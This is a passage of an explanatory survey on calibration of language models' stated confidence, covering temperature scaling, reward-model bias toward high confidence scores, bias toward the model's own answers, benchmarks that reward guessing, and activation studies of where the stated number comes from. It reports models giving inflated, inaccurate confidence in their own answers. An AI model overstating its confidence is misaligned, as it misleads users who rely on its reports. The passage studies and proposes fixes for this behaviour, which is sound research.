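If training has only sharpened the probabilities, it should be possible to soften them again. Kadavath and colleagues tried this with models that they had trained on human preferences to be helpful and harmless. The models' token probabilities looked very badly calibrated on three multiple-choice evaluations. The researchers then adjusted the temperature T, which changes each option's probability as follows:

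$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 2.5 changes probabilities of 97% and 3% to 80% and 20%, which lowers the model's confidence without changing its top answer. Kadavath and colleagues used this temperature for all three evaluations, and it largely fixed calibration on each one.

The same temperature worked on different tasks, which suggests that preference training had sharpened the probabilities by a similar amount across tasks and left most of their information intact. Under the formula for preference training, if the reward rises in proportion to the logarithm of an answer's probability before training, then training raises every probability to the same power, and a single temperature can reverse it exactly. If the reward favours some answers for other reasons, such as a confident tone, a single temperature can't remove all of the error.

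Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. The test dates from 2022, and developers have since used much more reinforcement learning.

### Why the repair doesn't work for a written number

Adjusting the temperature works on option probabilities because those probabilities are the confidence scores. When a model writes "95", the confidence score is the number it wrote, and the token probabilities only measure how likely the model was to write that number instead of another.

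Suppose a model gives 80% probability to writing 95, 15% to writing 90 and 5% to writing 60. At a temperature of 2.5, these probabilities become about 54%, 28% and 18%, and 95 is still the most likely number. If the model samples its number, the average falls from 92.5 to about 87, but only because it picks less likely numbers more often. Whether a particular answer gets 95 or 60 then depends more on chance, so the ranking of the answers gets worse.

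A developer therefore has to either correct the model's stated confidence afterward or train the model to state a different one. Correcting it requires graded questions to measure how often answers given a confidence of 95 are right.

### Reward models that prefer high numbers

The second approach requires some idea of where in training the high numbers come from. Leng and colleagues looked for the cause in preference training by comparing two models before and after it. The models were Llama3-8B, trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model, and Tulu-2-7B, trained with DPO. Both answered common-sense questions from CommonsenseQA and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over more of the scale before preference training, and most were near the top afterwards. The same pattern appeared on five other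 sets of questions.

Leng and colleagues then tested whether reward models favour replies with high confidence scores. They used RewardBench, a collection in which each prompt has a better ("chosen") reply and a worse ("rejected") one. They made two copies of the same reply and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for one and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the reply was a rejected one. When the rejected reply had a high score and the chosen reply had a low one, the reward models picked the rejected reply much more often than they did without scores.

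All the reward models tested had this bias, to different degrees. It was weaker when the prompt left out the instruction explaining the confidence scale. Most reward-model training data contains no requests for confidence and no confidence scores, so the line "Confidence: 2" is unfamiliar. A reward model may mark it down because it looks like part of an unhelpful reply, without having learned anything about confidence. Preferring a high confidence score is also a mistake only when the reply is bad, and a "rejected" reply may still be correct, since the label means only that it was the worse of two.

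### How much this bias matters in ordinary training

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than it was after supervised training, but their results for Llama3-8B mostly show the opposite. ECE fell in nine of twelve combinations of dataset and prompt, and accuracy rose in all nine. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose in most combinations, but usually by less than one percentage point.

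If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE estimates its average confidence. By this estimate, Llama3-8B's average confidence over the twelve combinations was about 94% before preference training, and ordinary PPO raised it only to about 95%. Most of this model's overconfidence was therefore present before a reward model had any influence.

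The bias had a much larger effect when the training included requests for confidence. In one version, Leng and colleagues added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts but kept the ordinary reward model. By the same estimate, average confidence rose to about 99%, and on some datasets AUROC was exactly 0.5. A reward model that gives higher rewards for high confidence scores can train a model to state them, but only if the model states scores during training.

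### Two repairs for the reward

The first repair, PPO-M, changes the reward model. Reward models normally learn from pairs of replies with the loss

$$L_{\text{preference}} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\big)$$

where R is the reward, y_c is the chosen reply, y_r is the rejected reply, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen reply gets the higher reward. Leng and colleagues took reward models that had already learned this and trained them further with a second loss:

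$$L_{\text{CRM}} = -\log \sigma\big(R(y_c, h) - R(y_c, l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(R(y_r, l) - R(y_r, h)\big)$$

Here h is a high confidence score and l is a low one, and the prompt always asks for a confidence score. The first term trains the reward model to give a chosen reply a higher reward when its score is high, and the second trains it to give a rejected reply a higher reward when its score is low. Suppose a rejected reply gets a reward of 2 with a high score and 1 with a low score. The second term is then −log σ(−1), or 1.31. If the two rewards are swapped, it falls to 0.31.

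The confidence scores are random and the preference data already exist, so nobody has to check any answers. Instead, the method assumes that the chosen reply deserves confidence. To make this assumption more plausible, the researchers kept only pairs with a large difference in quality wherever the data included ratings. In mathematics data, for example, a chosen and a rejected reply with similar ratings often reach the same answer.

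The second repair, PPO-C, keeps the ordinary reward model and changes the reward during training. It removes the confidence score from the reply, computes the reward r̂ for what is left, and then adds an adjustment:

$$r = \hat{r} + w\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

where r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. Suppose the average reward is 1. A reply with a reward of 3 gets 4.6 if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.4 if it stated 10%. A reply with a reward of 0 gets −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%.

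Unlike the Brier score, this adjustment doesn't reward honest intermediate values. Stating 100% earns the highest expected reward when the reply's expected quality is above average, and stating 0% does when it is below average. A model could therefore learn to separate good replies from bad ones without learning to state 70% for replies that are correct 70% of the time.

The table shows the results for Llama3-8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

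| Training | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: ECE | CommonsenseQA: AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 41.1% | 0.461 | 0.551 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 46.5% | 0.425 | 0.544 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 44.1% | 0.548 | 0.525 |
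| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 47.0% | 0.399 | 0.581 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 44.6% | 0.349 | 0.486 |

Both repairs had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO on all six datasets in this setting and hardly affected the model's general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ordinary PPO scored 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87. But AUROC stayed close to chance, so the repairs lowered stated confidence without making it much more useful for identifying errors. They also did little for questions the model could rarely answer. On GSM8K without written reasoning, accuracy was about 11% and ECE remained above 0.80.

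Leng and colleagues also added the two confidence terms to DPO. For Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, this lowered ECE from 0.177 to 0.051. Further DPO on the same pairs without the confidence terms lowered it to 0.116, so about half of the improvement came from the additional training data.

These experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Reward models trained on many confidence scores might not have this bias, and training that checks answers automatically may not use this kind of reward model.

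### A bias towards the model's own answers

The chat template contributes less than tuning to the error in the option probabilities. It also marks the assistant's messages, which gives the model an explicit way to distinguish text it wrote from text it received from someone else. Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that language models usually lack one.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether presenting an answer as the assistant's own changes the model's confidence in it. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's and asked for the model's confidence. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's message. The first four rows are averages over the six open models.

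| Test | P(True) | Stated number | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, each of four options | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 on MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The effect is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. A sycophantic model would have been more confident in the user's answer. The size of the effect differed greatly between models. On MMLU, stated confidence rose by 35 points for the larger Qwen3 but by only 1.5 points for the larger Llama.

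Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly trusts its own process, as if it would have given another answer had it not been sure. That can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn in the main test, so at least three of the four "own" answers were ones the model had not picked. A simpler possibility is that the assistant's messages in training data are mostly good answers. A model could learn from this that text in that position is usually right, which would make it overconfident when it has just written a mistake.

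The wording of the two prompts may also have contributed to the gap. When asking for a number or a phrase, the researchers referred to "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. Using "the answer" in both would show how much of the gap comes from position alone.

### Presenting the answer as the user's

Moving the answer into the user's message lowered the instruction-tuned models' average ECE on MMLU for all three confidence measures. For stated numbers, it fell from 0.608 to 0.429, not far above the base models' 0.393. For phrases, it fell from 0.501 to 0.240, better than the base models' 0.340. For P(True), it fell from 0.288 to 0.190, still about twice the base models' ECE.

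Because three of the four options are wrong, anything that lowers confidence in every option will appear to work on this test. The results on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MMLU without options are more convincing, because the models rated a single answer to each question. On these tests, the repair improved average ECE by 6 to 18 points, depending on the test and the method.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report AUROC, and the models' confidence in right and wrong answers overlapped heavily wherever the answer appeared. The fix may therefore correct only the overall level of confidence, without better separating right answers from wrong ones. It could also overcorrect. If a model is right 95% of the time and states 97% confidence, lowering that by 11 points to 86% would leave it underconfident.

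### Confidence given with little regard to the answer

The ratings of the four options also added up to far more than 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was about 198% to 315% when the options were in the assistant's message, and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's message. DINCO corrects for such totals, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute to the "suggestibility" of models that are shown a claim. If so, the models' bias towards their own answers would add to this effect.

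The model may also be overconfident because it barely uses the answer when it rates its confidence. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) tested this with instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B. They kept the question fixed, changed the answer, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each possible confidence rating. For trivia questions they used up to 30 answers that the model had produced, and for multiple-choice questions the four options.

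They measured the difference between two sets of probabilities, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + Q_i}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two sets are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if they have nothing in common. Most pairs of answers had a divergence near 0, but some had a much larger one. Seo and colleagues counted anything up to 0.1 as similar, which is generous. If one answer gets the top rating with 90% probability and another gets it with 50%, with the remaining probability on the next rating in both cases, the divergence is only about 0.10.

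In a second test, which did not depend on a threshold, the researchers replaced the answer with meaningless padding of the same length. The models whose results they show still mostly gave high ratings. Ratings that depended on the answer should have dropped when it was removed, although a model may fall back on its most common rating when given such unusual input.

Seo and colleagues call this neglect of the answer a primary cause of overconfidence. It helps explain why the stated confidences rank answers poorly, but something else must explain why they are high, since a model that ignored its answers could just as well give 20% every time. Such a model could even be calibrated, like the score that Xia and colleagues simulated from question difficulty alone.

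### Training the model to use its answer

To strengthen the link between answer and rating, Seo and colleagues trained models on trivia questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They needed only one to two thousand examples per model. Besides a term that preserves the model's ability to answer, the training had three aims:

1. The ratings for the right and the wrong answer should differ clearly, as measured by the divergence.
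2. The right answer should get the higher rating.
3. The two ratings should add up to 100%.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over ratings in letters and in numbers.

| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.169 | 0.104 | 0.562 | 0.770 |
| MMLU | 0.269 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.692 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.538 | 0.230 | 0.505 | 0.579 |

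Unlike the repairs to the reward, this training greatly improved the ranking of answers, including on MMLU, which was not in the training data. Accuracy changed by at most about three points, so the lower ECE did not come mainly from better answers. The gain was much smaller on logic questions, and this experiment does not show whether it would carry over to long reasoning.

The training also directly taught the models to give wrong answers low ratings, so its success alone doesn't show that the original problem was that they ignored the answer. Removing parts of the training gives better evidence. For Gemma on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.230 with only the term that preserves answering ability. Adding the requirement that ratings differ lowered it to 0.086, while instead adding the requirement that they sum to 100% lowered it only to 0.211. For Llama, the first requirement lowered ECE from 0.133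 to 0.062, and the second raised it to 0.325. On this test, the gains came from making the rating depend on the answer rather than from pushing ratings towards the middle of the scale.

After training, the ratings fell when the researchers replaced the answer with padding. This confirms that the training changed what the rating depended on.

### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) begins its explanation with the tests that developers try to do well on. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one says "I don't know" to the remaining 30 and the other guesses, the first scores 70 and the second scores 76 on average, with 24 wrong answers. Developers who select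 for the higher score will choose the model that guesses.

The same pressure favours precise answers over vague ones. A model asked for a birthday can earn the point only by naming a day, so "September 30" has a better chance of scoring than "sometime in autumn". Readers will usually take the exact date as a sign that the model knows the answer.

This explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it is a weaker explanation of the confidence they state. The usual benchmarks ignore stated confidence, so a model could write "20% sure" next to each guess and still score 76. The explanation would account for high stated confidence only if the habit of answering as though sure also affects how models respond when asked for their confidence, which is plausible but untested. Santosh Vempala, who presented *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in a talk, called the work "entirely theoretical".

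### When models are underconfident

A general tendency to overstate confidence can't explain every result. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in ConfidenceBench, and so was DeepSeek Flash when Meyer and colleagues asked for its confidence in a second call. DeepSeek was rating its own answers, so any bias towards them was not always enough to make it overconfident.

The questions used in training can also affect whether a model's confidence is too high or too low. When Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia alone, its P(IK) forecasts were mostly too low on other tasks. Adding three more tasks to the training changed the forecasts for GSM8K from mostly too low to too high. These were trained forecasts rather than numbers the model wrote.

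### Which experiment would separate the causes

There is good evidence that tuning makes token probabilities less calibrated, that reward models can teach a model to state high numbers, and that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. There is also good evidence that small models neglect the answer when stating their confidence, but as a cause of poor ranking rather than high stated numbers. It is plausible that models also state high numbers because they imitate people and because tests reward guessing, but no experiment here isolates either cause.

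*Wired for Overconfidence* proposes comparing the same model after pretraining, after training on demonstrations and after preference training. This would show at which stage the model starts stating high confidence, but researchers would also have to vary the training itself to find out why.

Leng and colleagues' design lacks one useful combination. They used the ordinary reward model both with and without requests for confidence, but they used the corrected one only with requests. Training with the corrected reward model and no requests would show whether its preference for high numbers affects ordinary preference training at all. The other causes need changes of their own:

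| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | The percentages in the pretraining text | The base model's numbers follow the change |
| Concentrated probability | The strength of the penalty β | Token probabilities sharpen as β falls, even if stated numbers stay the same |
| Biased reward model | The reward model, with no requests for confidence | Stated numbers fall with the corrected one |
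| Bias towards own answers | The share of wrong answers in the assistant's training messages | The gap between assistant and user messages shrinks as the share rises |
| Rewarded guessing | The points lost for a wrong answer | Stated numbers fall as the penalty rises |

The researchers would have to rate the same answers with the same wording at every stage. Otherwise a more accurate model could look better calibrated without becoming less confident, as Llama3-8B did after ordinary PPO.

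## What the stated number draws on inside the model

Retraining a model under different conditions takes a lot of compute, so some researchers look inside already trained models for the source of the stated number. They hope to determine whether the number reflects an assessment of the answer or is only plausible text.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) takes the sceptical view that a language model "has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes earlier work that reached a similar conclusion, that stated confidence mimics the language of the training data.

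*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence for this. For each stated confidence, it compares the influence of ten training examples that resembled the question and answer with that of ten that resembled the confidence statement. Examples about confidence that were unrelated to the question could have more influence, especially in OLMo2-13B, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. But a model could have learned how people write a rating from such examples and still choose the number by evaluating the answer.

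### How researchers read and change activations

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. When the model processes a token, attention lets it use earlier tokens but not later ones.

A linear probe estimates some quantity, such as the confidence the model is about to state, from the activations:

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_j w_j h_j$$

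Here the h's are the activations of one token at one layer. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit a set of examples, then test the probe on others. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

The weights of a probe also define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions u and v shows how closely they align:

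$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}$$

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

To find out what the stated number depends on, researchers have to change the model's activations. In steering, they average the activations for high-confidence answers, subtract the average for low-confidence answers, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model runs. In swapping, they copy a token's activations from one run into another. They can also block attention, which stops the model from using one token when it processes another.

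### A signal that forms before the request

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used all of these methods. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. The model first answered questions from TriviaQA. A new prompt then showed it a question and the answer it had given, followed by a line break and a request to choose, without reasoning, one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, after which the model wrote its choice.

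The model could compute its confidence only at that final colon, by looking back at the question and answer, or it could compute it right after reading the answer and retrieve it later. Activations at the line break after the answer can distinguish these possibilities, because the model processes the line break before the request for confidence, so the activations there cannot depend on that request.

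1. **Steering.** The researchers built a direction from 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 were correct, so the direction did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.
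2. **Restoring.** They replaced the answer with uninformative averages, and stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Putting back the original activations at the line break alone, in layer 25, recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Doing the same at the next token recovered none.
3. **Swapping.** They copied the line break's activations from a low-confidence answer into the run for a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had no such effect, so the line break carries information about confidence and not only about the content of the answer.
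4. **Blocking attention.** With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, they stopped the final colon from using the question and answer. This changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Stopping it from using the line break changed about 21%. Stopping the line break from using the answer changed about 20%, and this worked in earlier layers.

Together, these results show that information about confidence passes from the answer to the line break and from there to the colon, but also takes other routes. Restoring the line break recovered only a quarter of the lost confidence, and with the longer prompt, blocking the link between the line break and the colon had no effect. That prompt had more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the two, and some of these tokens probably carried the same information. Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored signal as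 the main source of the rating but not necessarily the only one.

The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that the signal forms automatically as the model answers. The prompt began by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given earlier. That sentence doesn't mention confidence, but it could lead the model to start reviewing the answer. The experiments would be easy to repeat without it.

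Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, and Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, mostly did too. Restoring and swapping activations at the line break also changed Magistral's ratings, but erasing them did not disrupt the ratings. Information about confidence built up during the model's reasoning, so it could probably use that information instead.

### More than token probability, but no better at ranking

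The stored signal seems to contain more than a copy of the answer's token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by summarising those probabilities in six ways, including their average, lowest value and variance. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

Steering also had no effect at the token just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a related result for three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. A direction based on how likely the model was to backtrack after proposing an answer did poorly at changing the model's stated confidence.

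These findings are evidence that the number is more than plausible text, but they don't make it a better guide to correctness. In Gemma 3 27B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The additional 38% describes what moves the rating, and much of that may have little to do with whether the answer is right. The ratings also varied between runs, with a correlation of 0.63 between those the model gave while answering and those it gave the same answers in the later prompt.

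A later experiment by Kumaran suggests that stated confidence also reflects how likely the model is to show its answer to a user. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to show the answer or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. In the four models that did not reason first, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49.

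The activations of Gemma 4 31B show the same split. Just after the answer, before the model was asked to decide, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The cosine between the two directions was −0.01. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model declined to answer, so this part of the signal affects behaviour.

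*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) concludes that stated confidence and token probability each capture only part of a richer internal signal. The stated number does seem to reflect how likely the model is to stand by its answer, but this is only a partial guide to whether the answer is true.

### Accuracy and stated confidence at right angles

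In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for information about accuracy that is missing from the stated number. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on questions from MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

One study sampled 50 answers to each question and calculated the share that were correct. It then trained a probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions correlated with the actual shares at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when the prompt told it to rate its chances without solving the problem. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the directions were at least 87.7 degrees apart.

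The two quantities could still be related. Suppose a token had only two activations, both high for easy questions and low for hard ones. If one probe read the first activation and another read the second, their directions would be at right angles, but their predictions would rise and fall together.

Miao and Ungar checked for this by comparing several directions for each quantity at once. The strongest correlation between any combinations was 0.40, and in most layers it was 0.23 to 0.36. Removing ten directions that predicted accuracy left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. The model therefore seems to make little use of the information that predicts accuracy when it states its confidence, though the two signals are not completely separate.

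The angle also depends on the prompt and on how researchers compute the directions. When Miao and Ungar used differences between averages instead of probe weights, the cosine rose to 0.26 in one layer. It fell to −0.63 with a prompt that asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem. They call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging confidence. But that prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so written reasoning can't have caused the reversal.

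They then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated number, steering the model on each question by the amount that would on average make it state the target the probe supplied. On MATH, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These figures compare the average of 50 stated numbers with the share of 50 solutions that were right, so a user who asks once should not expect the same accuracy.

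The improvement shows that the probe estimates accuracy well and that steering controls the stated number. It doesn't show that the model would state a better number if it could use its own information freely, because the target came from outside the model. A developer with such a probe could report its estimate directly and skip the steering.

### Components that push the number up

*Wired for Overconfidence* looks for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on PopQA and NQOpen, two sets of short factual questions, and on MMLU. The models answered each question and then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

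The researchers replaced the model's wrong answers with correct ones and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. They then selected the cases in which confidence fell sharply, meaning that the model had been much surer of its own wrong answer than of the correct one. To find where the difference arose, they estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the model's preference for writing a high number instead of a low one.

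In each model, 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the preference for high numbers, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of it. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, at least eight of the top ten were the same for PopQA and NQOpen, so the cause does not seem to be specific to one set of questions.

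These components hardly respond to whether the answer is true. On PopQA, the researchers replaced Qwen's wrong answers with the right answer, a plausible wrong one or an unrelated phrase of similar length. For example, when the model had wrongly given a man's occupation as "architect", the replacements were "politician", "priest" and "board game". The preference for high numbers fell by 8.5 points on their scale with the right answer, 7.7 with the plausible wrong one and 8.7 with the unrelated phrase. The model was confident in its original answer because it had chosen it, and this bias can't depend only on where the text appears, since all the replacements were also in the assistant's message.

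The choice of cases limits this conclusion. The researchers had selected cases in which inserting the right answer lowered confidence, so they were unlikely to find components that favour the truth. In other cases, inserting the right answer raised confidence, and the ten components most responsible were entirely different.

To reduce overconfidence, they subtracted a direction from the top ten components while the model wrote its rating. The table shows ECE before and after the subtraction, at the strength that worked best.

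| Model | PopQA | NQOpen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.551 → 0.103 | 0.281 → 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.570 → 0.020 | 0.507 → 0.088 | 0.171 → 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.647 → 0.068 | 0.626 → 0.109 | – |

Lower calibration error did not always make the stated number more useful. For Llama on PopQA, increasing the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The stated numbers moved closer to the average accuracy but separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The researchers did not report AUROC.

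A standard rescaling of the written numbers, fitted on half the questions, gave a lower ECE than the intervention in all four settings where the two were compared. Someone with graded questions therefore has no practical reason to change the model's activations. The experiment is more useful as evidence about where the high numbers come from.

### Whether the findings can all hold

The three sets of results are compatible if the written number combines a self-assessment with an upward push:

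$$\text{stated confidence} = \text{self-assessment} + \text{push}$$

Where these processes occur in the model fits this account. In Gemma 3 27B, the assessment appears just after the answer and reaches the final token later. In Qwen2.5-3B, the components that raise the number act at the final token, mostly in the last third of the layers. A model could therefore store a reasonable assessment and distort it while writing the number, perhaps because of its training. But these findings come from different models, and nobody has yet shown both steps in the same one.

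How much harm the push does depends on whether it varies. If it adds 20 points to every answer, assessments of 50% and 70% become 70% and 90%, so their order is preserved and rescaling can correct the values. But assessments of 85% and 95% both become 100%, and no rescaling can separate them. If the push is larger for answers that the model strongly prefers, it can also cause a wrong answer to rank above a right one.

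Miao and Ungar go further and call the problem "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) interprets the evidence the same way. On this view, the model contains a good estimate of its accuracy, and users would benefit greatly if the written number reflected it.

The benefit may be smaller for two reasons. Miao and Ungar's probe reads the activations before the model answers, so it may mostly detect which questions are hard, which doesn't help to choose between two answers to the same question. And in Gemma 4 31B, the probe for correctness did about as well as a combination of the option probabilities and two kinds of stated confidence, so researchers could get nearly the same information without looking inside the model.

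Other studies also find that activations add little. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, such as the category of the question. The paper points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and that a model need not represent this relation. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding activations to signals from the output raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06. Cho and colleagues' classifier did much better on TruthfulQA, but it classified answers that the researchers had supplied.

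Stated confidence therefore most likely draws on a real assessment, but one that tracks how strongly the model favors its answer more closely than whether the answer is correct. The components that inflate the number make this worse. Correcting them would bring stated confidence closer to the model's accuracy on average, but might not reveal many more errors.

### The experiment that would decide

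Kumaran's comparison of stated confidence with later decisions included large and closed models, but the main experiments on activations used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, mostly with short answers and no reasoning. Larger models may represent confidence differently, and a model's confidence can vary between the claims in a long answer. The studies also measure different things, since Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances of being correct before answering, while models in the other experiments rated an answer they had already given.

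Models may also differ in how much their statements reflect their internal states. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers tampered with the activations of eight open models and ran sham trials for comparison. Stated confidence distinguished tampered trials from sham trials better than chance in only two models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct performed best. Its confidence averaged 62% after tampering and 86% after a sham, but the AUROC was only 0.65. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the wider evidence is mixed on whether models have special access to their own states.

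A decisive experiment would use a single model throughout and compare its right and wrong answers to the same question, so that question difficulty could not explain the results. Researchers would first train a probe to predict correctness from the activations just after the answer. If the probe could not tell right answers from wrong ones, the model would have little hidden knowledge at that point for the stated number to reflect.

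The researchers would then swap those activations between the two answers. If the stated number did not move with the activations, the sceptics would be right that it does not depend on an assessment stored there. If it did, the researchers should check whether it tracked the right answer or the one the model gives most often. They could distinguish the two by testing questions that the model usually gets wrong.

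Finally, they would weaken the components that raise the stated number and measure AUROC as well as ECE. If AUROC rose towards the probe's, those components would have been masking useful information. If all the stated numbers fell but kept the same order, only the scale would have been wrong, and a developer could correct it without access to the model's activations.

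## Correcting the score by rescaling or training

Developers can improve confidence scores without making more calls per question. Rescaling adjusts the scores afterwards, using a set of questions with known answers, and doesn't change the model. It takes almost no computation but doesn't improve the ranking of answers. Training the model to produce better scores can improve both calibration and ranking, but it requires access to the model's weights and may change its answers.

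### Rescaling a written number

Temperature scaling normally works on a network's raw scores before they become probabilities, but a written number is already a probability. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, show that applying the usual formula to it directly causes a distortion. With two labels, the formula squeezes every number into the range from 27% to 73%, so a stated 99% becomes about 73% before the developer has fitted anything. They take logarithms first, which turns the stated probabilities back into usable raw scores. For an answer that can only be right or wrong, this is the temperature formula that Kadavath and colleagues used, applied to q and 1 − q:

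$$q_{\text{new}} = \frac{q^{1/\tau}}{q^{1/\tau} + (1-q)^{1/\tau}}$$

where q is the stated confidence and τ is a single number chosen to fit the graded questions. Suppose answers at 95% are right only 70% of the time. A τ of 3.5 turns 95% into 70%, 90% into 65% and 60% into 53%.

Wang and colleagues had Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral state a probability for every label in three text classification tasks, and fitted τ on about 2,000 to 5,000 labelled texts per task. ECE fell in all 18 comparisons, and accuracy didn't change. Mixtral's ECE on emotion classification fell from 0.169 to 0.049. Claude 3 Sonnet was underconfident about film reviews, and a τ of 0.64 raised its stated confidence and cut its ECE from 0.052 to 0.010.

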